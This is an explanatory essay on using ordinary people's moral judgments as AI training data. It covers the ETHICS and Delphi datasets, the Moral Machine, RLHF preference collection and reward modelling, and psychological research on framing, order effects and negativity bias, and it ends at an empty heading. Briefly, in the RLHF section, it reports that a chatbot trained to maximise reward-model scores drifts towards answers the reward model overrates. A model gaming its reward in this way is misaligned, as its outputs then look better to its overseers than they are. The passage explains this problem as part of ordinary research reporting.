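# Are Ordinary People's Moral Judgments Good Training Data for AI?

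## How do ordinary people's moral judgments become training data?

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI system to infer what people value from their judgments, choices or feedback, so that nobody has to write those values out as rules. Much of the data consists of lay moral judgments, which are verdicts on right, wrong, better or worse from people with no special training in ethics. Developers pay such people or recruit them through websites, collect their verdicts on described situations or on a chatbot's answers, and fit a model to the results. Whether this works depends partly on the verdicts. Psychologists have found that moral judgments shift with the wording and order of the cases, and that people weigh harm and wrongdoing more heavily than good. A model that predicts such judgments accurately may well reproduce these tendencies.

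Developers turn to human judgment because nobody has managed to state human values completely. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, point out that people have never put much of what they want into words, and warn that a system given an incomplete list could follow it to the letter with bad results, as in the story of King Midas. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human feedback to have its largest advantage over other techniques where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. Morality seems to fit that description. Almost anyone can say that pocketing a penny from the street is acceptable and that taking cash from a wallet lying there is not, but it is much harder to write a rule that sorts every such pair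 correctly.

Ordinary people's moral judgments become training data in two main ways. Sometimes people read a description of a situation and give only a moral verdict. More often, in chatbot training, people compare two answers to the same request, and their choice combines any moral judgment with judgments of usefulness, accuracy and tone.

### Verdicts on described situations

The ETHICS dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues contains more than 130,000 examples. Most come from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers who passed a qualification test wrote short scenarios, which other workers then relabelled. The tasks follow several moral theories. Workers might write reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating one person differently from another for the justice task, or good and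 bad excuses for refusing a request for the duty task. For utilitarianism, they wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the viewpoint of a typical American.

The part of the dataset closest to everyday morality contains about 21,000 scenarios in which a narrator describes doing something, each labeled by whether the act was clearly wrong. Roughly half are short texts written by Mechanical Turk workers. The longer ones come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a decision and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. Elsewhere they removed scenarios on which the workers disagreed, and they avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The remaining judgments are uncontroversial, at least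 within the countries sampled; annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels. Filtering for agreement does not remove a bias that nearly all the voters share.

ETHICS began as a test of what models know about morality, and its designers thought it too small to teach them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built the Commonsense Norm Bank for training, as they describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They combined four existing collections, including the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, and used the resulting 1.7 million judgments to train Delphi, a model that takes a description of an action and gives a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". By far the largest source, Social Chemistry, consists of rules of thumb about everyday conduct. Jiang and colleagues did not separate morality from manners, so the bank covers talking loudly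 in a library as well as more serious matters.

People made fewer than 1.7 million judgments, because the team used a program to create additional examples from existing ones. For instance, the program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a negated version with the opposite label. The people who made the judgments were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

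The Moral Machine, a website launched from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, presents visitors with dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Each screen asks "What should the self-driving car do?" and shows two outcomes, each fatal to a different group. A session has thirteen dilemmas, which vary nine factors: the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are human, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than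 for elderly ones. Users chose to take part, and most of those who gave demographic details were men, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against taking the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

These dilemmas descend from the trolley case, in which harming one person would save several others. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed variants. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. In both versions one person dies to save five, but in the footbridge version the death is the means of rescue rather than a side effect, and the rescuer must use force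 on the victim's body. The Moral Machine site also offered these classic cases, and Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 participants in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch version and 51% in the footbridge version, and support was lower for the footbridge sacrifice in all 42 countries.

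### Comparisons of a chatbot's answers

Lay judgments first reached chatbots on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model gives high scores. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe the first stage in unusual detail. Crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse of the two. The first batch alone contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

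Bai and colleagues say they did not try to define "harmful" for their workers and largely left them to their own intuitions, hoping for something like the wisdom of crowds. But the crowd was small, with about twenty people producing some 80% of the data when the team reviewed its most prolific contributors. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the company's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from pairs of nearly equal quality, but 63% is low for labels that are supposed to reflect the company's idea of harmlessness.

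PRISM, a dataset built largely in reaction to such samples, draws on a wider range of people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States chosen to resemble the census. In late 2023 these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They were asked to raise something that mattered to their values in some conversations, and something people in their community would disagree about in others. Topics included abortion, immigration and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so later users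 of the data can examine whose preferences a model has learned. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

### From verdicts to a trained model

Developers discard some of the information in people's judgments almost as soon as they collect it. Bai and colleagues let annotators mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Nathan Lambert reports in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that almost everyone reduces comparisons to preference pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels don't show whether the rejected answer was slightly tactless or monstrous.

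The next step, aggregation, turns many people's verdicts into one standard. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) give the most explicit version, a decision procedure for cars built from Moral Machine data. From 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, they estimated how much weight each voter gave to each feature of a dilemma, such as the number or age of the victims. They combined these weights into a single summary. In a new dilemma, the system adds up the weighted features of each option and picks the option with the highest total. They also proved that, for the type of model they used, all the common voting rules would accept this option, so the designer doesn't have to choose among them.

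The scheme does not protect minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses it for a population of two groups and finds that it gives voters a reason to misreport their views. Whenever strategic voting settles into a stable pattern in which neither group randomises, the larger group prevails in every case.

In RLHF there is usually no separate vote. Developers pool the pairs from all annotators and fit one reward model to the pool, so the aggregation happens inside the fitting. The model takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

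P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula can be derived by assuming that an annotator's impression of each answer equals its score plus random noise, that the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and that the annotator picks the answer with the higher impression. When the scores are equal, each answer has a one-half probability of being picked. As the gap between the scores grows, the probability of picking the higher-scoring answer approaches one. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it.

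Suppose annotators compare two pieces of advice about the switch case, A (divert the trolley) and B (leave it alone), and 81% prefer A, the same share that endorsed the sacrifice in the survey. The formula gives 0.81 when r(A) − r(B) is about 1.45, since 1/(1 + exp(−1.45)) is about 0.81. If 51% prefer pushing in the footbridge case, again matching the survey, the difference in r between pushing and not pushing is only about 0.04.

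Neither number measures how much better one course of action is. A gap of 1.45 could mean that four people in five are certain of one answer and the other one is certain of the opposite, or that everyone leans mildly the same way. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly point out that if people prefer giving a donor kidney to a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

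For every pair, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's actual choice, then adjusts the model to make the negative logarithm of that probability smaller. With a gap of 1.45 between the two scores, this quantity is about 0.21 if the label agrees with the scores and about 1.66 if it contradicts them, so surprising labels change the model more. Bai and colleagues checked the outcome by comparing predicted with actual choices. A reward model trained on helpfulness data alone predicted the rate of agreement very well, and one trained on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident. This check shows only how well the scores predict what these annotators would choose.

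In the last stage, the reward model's scores replace the annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes how this works. The chatbot answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The paper also specifies a penalty that grows as the chatbot's choice of words drifts from that of the model it started as. Without this penalty, training for higher scores would lead the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues met the same problem. Their scores were trustworthy within the range they had tested but became unreliable as training pushed towards much higher ones.

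### The case for asking ordinary people

Defenders of lay data first argue that crowdsourcing platforms can supply far more ethical judgments than any panel of philosophers could, and that many judgments are needed to cover the range of situations people face. Jiang and colleagues contrast this "bottom-up" method with the "top-down" method of giving a system a few general principles. Those principles can conflict in ordinary life. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people, and neither rule determines which takes priority. Jiang and colleagues compare moral rulebooks to early artificial intelligence, whose hand-written logic proved too brittle for the variety of the real world, while systems that learned from many examples did far better.

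In 1951 John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" that involved putting many cases to many people and looking for the pattern behind their judgments. He had no means of carrying it out, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way to do so at scale.

Another argument for collecting many people's views on simple, familiar cases is that the developer relies less on private moral opinions. A developer who writes down principles must decide which ones deserve consideration at all. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that ethicists have debated the true principles for centuries without agreeing, so a designer who needs an answer now should aggregate what people think. Awad and colleagues argue in the Moral Machine paper that even if ethicists did agree on how driverless cars should behave, their work would be useless if the public rejected the result and refused to buy the cars. They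 do not infer that the public is right. German guidelines from 2017 forbid distinguishing between victims by age, despite the public's strong preference for sparing the young, and Awad and colleagues conclude only that a government taking this position must be ready to explain it.

The claim about developers' values is only partly true, and Jiang and colleagues concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. Researchers chose the five moral perspectives in ETHICS, set the threshold of 95% agreement and left out capital punishment. Someone at Anthropic told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". When developers collect lay judgments, they leave the verdicts to others but still choose the cases, people and instructions. This reduces their discretion but also makes what remains of it harder to see.

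Averaging many people's moral judgments cancels out idiosyncratic errors, but it does not remove an error that most people make in the same direction, and a larger sample only measures that error more precisely. Vincent Conitzer and co-authors suggest that because idiosyncratic errors cancel out, aggregation could produce a system morally better than any individual, and Noothigattu and colleagues cite this suggestion with approval. Jiang and colleagues accept shared error as the crucial limitation of the bottom-up method, and note that Rawls came to hold that principles of justice must correct people's judgments as well as be checked against them. The case for lay data therefore weakens to the extent that people share the same errors.

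### Human preference data in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone for this part of training. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and describes a growing reliance on model-generated data. In constitutional AI, for example, developers write down principles and a model uses them to produce or judge answers, so AI feedback does work that annotators used to do. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check, without relying on opinion. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when no answer is simply correct. Most moral questions that users ask a chatbot are of that kind.

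Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human judgment goes into a current model. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process, noting that contracts with data vendors often restrict publication and that very few openly released models come with their human preference data and the method of collecting it. Chalkidis found that developers say little about how they select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the labels, and that recent documents leave out the collection of human feedback. AI feedback does not remove lay judgment, since the judging model learned from human writing and often from earlier human ratings. Written principles shift part of the moral decision from annotators to whoever drafts the principles, and Chalkidis found that the documentation is often unclear about who the drafters are and what authority they have.

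## How much do wording and order change people's moral judgments?

Framing effects are the best-studied candidates for shared errors that averaging cannot remove. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is presented, not by any morally relevant difference. Researchers can test for one without knowing the right verdict by giving two similar groups the same facts in different words. If the groups reach different verdicts, some people must be mistaken.

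### The disease problem

The most famous example is a 1981 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
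|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so the two certain options have the same outcome. The two gambles are also equivalent, and they too save 200 people on average. Someone could reasonably prefer either the certain option or the gamble, but the preference should be the same in both wordings. Instead, a large majority chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and a large majority chose the gamble when they were described as deaths. Describing the same outcome in positive or negative terms is called valence framing.

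Tversky and Kahneman asked people which programme they favoured, and a person can favour one without thinking the other wrong. For that reason the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton leaves the disease problem out of her review, *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014). Chatbot developers have less reason to leave it out. Their annotators also say which of two things they prefer, so the disease problem may resemble the annotators' task more closely than a question about right and wrong does.

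### The average effect

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled the published experiments to find out how typical the disease problem is. From 3,613 articles, they kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described equivalent options both positively and negatively, and concerned a moral subject such as harm to others, fairness or honesty.

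They expressed the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In between-subjects experiments, where each person sees only one wording, the average effect was 0.50.

That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. McDonald and colleagues found few small experiments with weak effects and a large cluster of results right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. They corrected for this with a method called trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing results until the small experiments spread evenly around the average. It added 93 results and lowered d to 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. The interval doesn't account for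 uncertainty about how many unpublished experiments there are.

These numbers are easier to understand as shares of people. Multiplying d by π/√3, about 1.81, gives the approximate difference in log-odds between the two wordings. On a question that splits people evenly overall, a d of 0.50 means that about 61% choose an option in one wording and 39% in the other. A d of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result corresponds to a d of about 1.2, which is much larger than the effect in the average experiment.

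An effect of a given size changes fewer people's verdicts when most people already agree. If 95% agree with a verdict under one wording, an effect of d = 0.50 would still leave about 88% agreeing under the less favourable wording. A dataset that keeps only near-unanimous cases, as ETHICS does, should therefore contain few verdicts that a typical valence frame could overturn. In close cases, even the corrected effect can change which option wins a majority.

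The size of framing effects does not seem to depend much on who takes part or whether they do so online. The average d was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other people, a difference that chance could easily produce. Online and laboratory experiments both averaged 0.50. These results don't suggest that developers can avoid framing effects by recruiting outside universities, or that recruiting online makes the effects worse.

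It is less clear how far the average applies to moral judgment in general. In one comparison of 243 results, 116 came from the unmodified disease problem and another 91 from versions that changed the catastrophe or the number of lives, together about 85% of the evidence. The unmodified problem also produced a somewhat larger effect than the other results, 0.55 against 0.46. Effects varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. The variation McDonald and colleagues estimated implies true effects from roughly zero in some experiments to above 1 in others, before any correction for publication bias.

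### Saving, killing and the order of cases

Trolley cases allow a simpler change of wording, because each involves both a rescue and a death. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave all participants the same dilemmas, but worded them in terms of killing for half and saving for the other half. The wording strongly influenced the answers. People were more willing to divert the trolley when they read about saving the five than when they read about killing the one, although everyone knew that diverting it would save five and kill one.

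Later experiments found the same kind of effect. In *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, 591 undergraduates read a positive, neutral or negative version of either the switch or the footbridge case, and the frame again affected their judgments. The philosophers Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a larger online study whose design they registered in advance. In one of their cases, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. A man called Carl can draw it away by making a noise, but the shark would then kill a fisherman in its path. All participants read this description and then rated the claim that Carl should make the noise. The claim ended with the swimmers "being saved" for one group and with the fisherman "being killed" for the other, and this difference shifted laypeople's ratings.

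Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects and found the largest in a version of the disease problem. Only that version and the shark case changed laypeople's judgments by their stricter statistical test. They now think that one of the other three, the supposed tendency for people to judge an act differently when they perform it themselves, is probably not a real effect. Researchers therefore have to establish each framing effect separately.

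The order of cases can change people's judgments even when the wording stays the same. In a 2008 experiment that Demaree-Cotton reviews, 94% of participants who judged the switch case first found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78% of those who had just judged the footbridge case. The share who thought diverting the trolley was a duty fell from 34% to 11%. Judging the switch case first had little effect on judgments of the footbridge case, where 46% accepted pushing the man in one order and 48% in the other. Perhaps people who have just rejected pushing somebody notice that diverting the trolley also kills someone, and try to stay consistent.

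Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, found that changing the order of cases could reverse the majority judgment. Their participants judged five trolley cases, starting with either the most or the least agreeable one. In the switch case, 32% of those who started with the most agreeable case said that the agent should not divert the trolley, compared with 68% of those who started with the least agreeable. Judgments of three other cases shifted by between 28 and 40 percentage points, while judgments of pushing barely changed. The sizes of these shifts are very uncertain because only twenty-five people saw each order. A rough 95% interval for the 36-point shift in the switch case runs from 10 to 62 points.

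Order effects also appear outside trolley cases. In a 1996 experiment, people read about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When the version with a stranger as the buyer came first, 88% judged the lie worse if told to a friend, compared with 66% when the version with a friend came first. However, Petrinovich and O'Neill found a clear order effect in only one of their three series of dilemmas. Training in ethics may not prevent order effects, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that professional philosophers shift as much as other people.

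Annotators usually judge many cases in a row, as visitors to the Moral Machine site do. Developers can shuffle the cases so that no order dominates. If half the annotators saw the switch case first and half saw it after the footbridge case, about 86% would find diverting the trolley acceptable. This figure averages the two orders equally, but it still depends on which other cases the annotators saw.

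Asking people to compare acts instead of rating each one separately can reverse their moral rankings. *Moral preference reversals*, which covers six studies with 719 participants, contrasts directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save only a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but judged the indirect killing as worse when they considered the two together, perhaps because the numbers saved are easier to weigh side by side. A project that collects ratings, like PRISM, and one that collects comparisons, like Anthropic's, could therefore get different moral rankings from the same people.

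### Smells and disgust

Psychologists once thought that moral judgments were also swayed by incidental disgust, meaning disgust that has nothing to do with the act being judged. In a series of experiments, people who had just smelled or tasted something foul, or had looked at revolting pictures, condemned wrongdoing more harshly than others did. The finding supported a theory that quick emotional reactions drive moral judgment and that reasoning mostly supplies justifications afterwards.

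Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies of incidental disgust and found an average effect of only d = 0.11, which amounts to about 53% against 47% on an evenly split question. The published studies averaged 0.17, and the unpublished ones they collected from researchers averaged 0.03. When they used the trim-and-fill method to correct the published studies for publication bias, the estimate fell to −0.01, essentially zero. Foul smells and tastes had larger effects than pictures, and imagining something disgusting had essentially none. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced a difference.

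The same correction left valence framing with a d of 0.22, so the evidence for framing is considerably stronger. It would be stronger still if McDonald and colleagues had collected unpublished experiments, as Landy and Goodwin did, instead of estimating statistically what was missing. The philosopher Joshua Knobe, in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), draws a similar contrast between framing and a wider body of research on how incidental surroundings, such as a dirty desk or a hot drink in the hand, affect judgment. Many of those findings failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up well. Anyone collecting moral judgments therefore has more reason to worry about the text of the task than about the room where annotators read it.

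### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

In *Framing moral intuitions* (2008), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used these experiments to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. He argued that framing affects moral judgments in many circumstances, that judgments are unreliable in those circumstances, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that a moral judgment made in those circumstances can still be justified, but only with independent support from an inference. His argument doesn't require knowing which judgments are correct. If people judge that turning the trolley is right under one description and wrong under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments must be false.

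Demaree-Cotton replies that a process can be open to some influence and still be reliable enough, depending on how often the frame determines the verdict. To estimate this, she subtracts the percentage of people who made a judgment in one frame from the percentage who made it in the other. If 90% call an act right in one version and 20% in the other, the frame decides the verdict for 70% of people. She applied this method to published experiments on order and wording and found a typical difference of about 20 points, so on average about 80% of people would have given the same answer in either frame. The 20% figure is well below 45%, which was Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable risk of error.

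She also expects everyday judgments to be steadier than these figures suggest. Experimenters tend to use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and research outside ethics has found that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes. Few people would change their view of torturing a child because of the wording. Andow (2018), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested whether framing affects judgments about whether a feature of a case matters morally at all. He found enough resistance to framing to put the burden of proof on those who doubt such judgments, but not enough to defend them confidently. People may therefore be more consistent about which considerations matter than about what to do when they conflict.

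The philosopher Joshua May similarly argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* that framing changes only a minority of moral judgments, and by small amounts. Victor Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that sweeping attacks on moral belief face a dilemma, because the influence in question either is not a main basis of the beliefs or does not make them unjustified. On this view, framing might discredit particular judgments, but not morality as a whole.

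McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object to the statistics. Subtracting one group's percentage from another's shows only the net change, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60% approve of an act in one wording and 40% in the other. Those figures would result if 20% of people changed their minds, but also if everyone did, with the 60% who approved in the first wording disapproving in the second and the other 40% doing the reverse. The share who would change their minds could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Demaree-Cotton's estimate assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. That is plausible for most people when the wording plainly favours one side, but a between-subjects experiment cannot confirm it.

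The range is narrower when most people give the same answer. For the switch case that went from 94% to 78%, the share of people who would change their answer must be between 16% and 28%. For the disease problem, it must be between 50% and 94%.

The obvious remedy is to show the same people both versions, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis contributed such results. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such experiments could understate the effect, because people who recognise the case may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent.

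Both sides also need to separate stability from accuracy. Suppose Demaree-Cotton is right that 20% of people would answer differently in the other frame, and that people meet the two frames equally often. Each of those people is right in at most one frame, so framing accounts for errors in at least 10% of all verdicts. The other 80%, whose answers stay the same, could be right in both frames or wrong in both, and we can't tell which from framing experiments.

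Several frames may also affect a judgment at once. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of determining a verdict, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of them did. Demaree-Cotton raises this possibility herself and notes that nobody had tested how frames combine. Seven years later, McDonald and colleagues still listed the question as open.

The acceptable level of unreliability depends on how the judgments will be used. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue that framing would be a problem even if May's low estimates were correct. In their later meta-analysis, they add that an error rate that is harmless in a questionnaire may be unacceptable where moral mistakes break up families or deepen political conflict. A developer who trains a widely used model on these judgments has reason to set a strict standard, because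 the model could repeat the same mistake in many conversations.

### Are the two wordings really equivalent?

All of this assumes that the two versions of a case give people the same information, and some psychologists and philosophers doubt that they do. In the disease problem, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. The certain option would then be better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. "400 people will die" might suggest at least 400 deaths, which would make the gamble the better choice. People who read the options this way would have good reason to switch, and their answers would be consistent.

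A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article made a related objection about the shark case. Calling an act a killing may suggest that the agent intends to kill, and in ordinary life acts with that intention usually are worse. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story suggests that Carl wants the fisherman dead, so people who infer it have misread the case. But they accepted that the wording might trigger a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere and fails here. Demaree-Cotton makes the strongest objection of this kind. In some experiments, the person who must act is "you" instead of "Jim". She argues that this changes the case itself, because people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

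McDonald and colleagues reply that the objection has to be argued case by case, and that differing judgments under truly equivalent frames would still show unreliability. The reply is fair, but most of their evidence comes from the disease problem and its variants, so a convincing objection to that one case would weaken much of the meta-analysis. The objection is weaker against order effects, because the wording of each case stays the same, although people may still learn something from the case they read first.

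Knobe instead interprets people's judgments as inconsistent but stable. He reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at the same time: the certain option seems right when the outcomes are described as people saved, the gamble seems right when they are described as people dying, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ between the two. All three persist after he notices the conflict, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer learns how it works. If he is right, asking annotators the same question again in the same words will not reveal the inconsistency, because they will keep giving the answer that goes with that wording.

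## Do people weigh harm and wrongdoing more heavily than good?

When the disease problem describes the outcomes as deaths, most people would rather gamble than accept the certain loss of 400 lives. A common explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Psychologists treat this as a special case of negativity bias, the tendency to weigh bad things more heavily than good things of equal size.

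Negativity bias is harder to detect than a framing effect. Someone can consistently give a death twice the weight of a rescue, so comparing their answers to two wordings of the same case would not reveal the bias. (Whether this weighting is a mistake is a separate question.) Researchers instead have to match something bad with something equally good and see which gets the stronger response. They have done this mostly with questionnaires, not with data collected for AI training, so conclusions about such data are largely inferences.

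### Four forms of negativity bias

Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, distinguish four forms, each of which has a moral counterpart.

| Form | Meaning | Moral example |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | A bad thing has more impact than a good thing of the same size | People blame a $100 theft from a charity more than they praise a $100 gift to it |
| Steeper gradients | The impact of bad things grows faster as they come closer in space or time | Blame rises sharply between thinking about a misdeed and planning it, while praise for a good deed rises little |
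| Dominance | A mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts | One cruel act ruins the reputation of someone known for many kind ones |
| Differentiation | People make finer distinctions among bad things | The law separates knowing, reckless and negligent harm, but has no matching terms for doing good |

Potency and dominance are easy to confuse. If losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, that is potency. The two feelings should then cancel out when both events happen together, so if the combination still feels bad, that is dominance. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four.

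Rozin and Royzman also describe cases where bad does not outweigh good. Someone who acts both honestly and dishonestly tends to seem dishonest, but someone who acts brilliantly once and stupidly three times still seems intelligent. A likely reason is that people give most weight to behaviour that is rare and revealing, and dishonesty reveals more than honesty does, while brilliance reveals more than stupidity. Memory also tends to favour good events, and their own unpublished data did not reliably show that people mind losing money more than they enjoy winning it.

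In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that psychologists should reject the general principle that bad is stronger than good, because they have used "stronger" to mean too many things. An influential review by Baumeister and colleagues counted both slower and faster processing of bad information as evidence of strength. With definitions that loose, almost any difference can confirm the principle. The objection has less force against a claim that specifies its measure, such as the claim that people blame bad acts more than they praise equally good ones.

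### Harming and helping the environment

One of the best-known moral asymmetries comes from an experiment in a Manhattan park. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit. The programme will also harm the environment in one version and help it in the other. In both, the chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment, and the side effect happens as predicted. Of the people who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally.

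A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. His order moves soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it. The harm was called intentional by 77%, and the help by about 30%. Across both experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while praise for the help averaged 1.4.

That gap is roughly 1.5 standard deviations, about three times the average valence framing effect before correction. But giving harm more weight than help may not explain all of it. Although the two stories differ by a single word, the chairman's indifference counts against him in both. He is callous about the harm, and he earns no credit for a benefit he didn't care about.

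Some philosophers suspect that people call the harm intentional only to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman, and don't really believe it. Lindauer and Southwood tested this in 2021 by asking people about a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly and deserves blame. People tended to accept it, which suggested that they would drop the word "intentionally" if they could condemn him another way. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, doubted that people who accepted this long statement agreed with every part of it. They asked 67 people to rank four statements covering every combination of intention and responsibility. About 52% ranked highest the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserves blame, and 21% the one saying he deserves blame but did not do it intentionally,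 so most people who call the harm intentional apparently believe it.

If so, moral judgments can enter a dataset through questions that look factual. A developer might ask annotators whether the person in a story acted on purpose, intending to use the answers as neutral descriptions. But their answers would probably depend partly on whether they disapproved of the result.

They might also depend on where the annotators live. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, gave a similar story to 348 people, replacing the company head with a village high chief where that suited local custom. Knobe's pattern was clear in the United States, South Korea and one group in Mexico, and weaker in Costa Rica, Honduras and a group of Guatemalan migrant workers. It reversed in a Samoan village, where people were more likely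 to call the help intentional than the harm. The difference was in the same direction in a village in Vanuatu, but could be due to chance. About half of the Samoans who read both versions answered them differently, and only 27% of that half followed Knobe's pattern.

Follow-up experiments linked the reversal to how people saw the leader's status. Robbins and colleagues also cite conflicting results from Indian participants. Hindi-speaking students at two American universities showed the usual effect, but a later comparison found the reverse among people in India. American crowdworkers supplied most of the judgments in ETHICS, the Commonsense Norm Bank and Anthropic's early comparisons, so those datasets probably lean towards the American pattern.

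### Matching good deeds with bad ones

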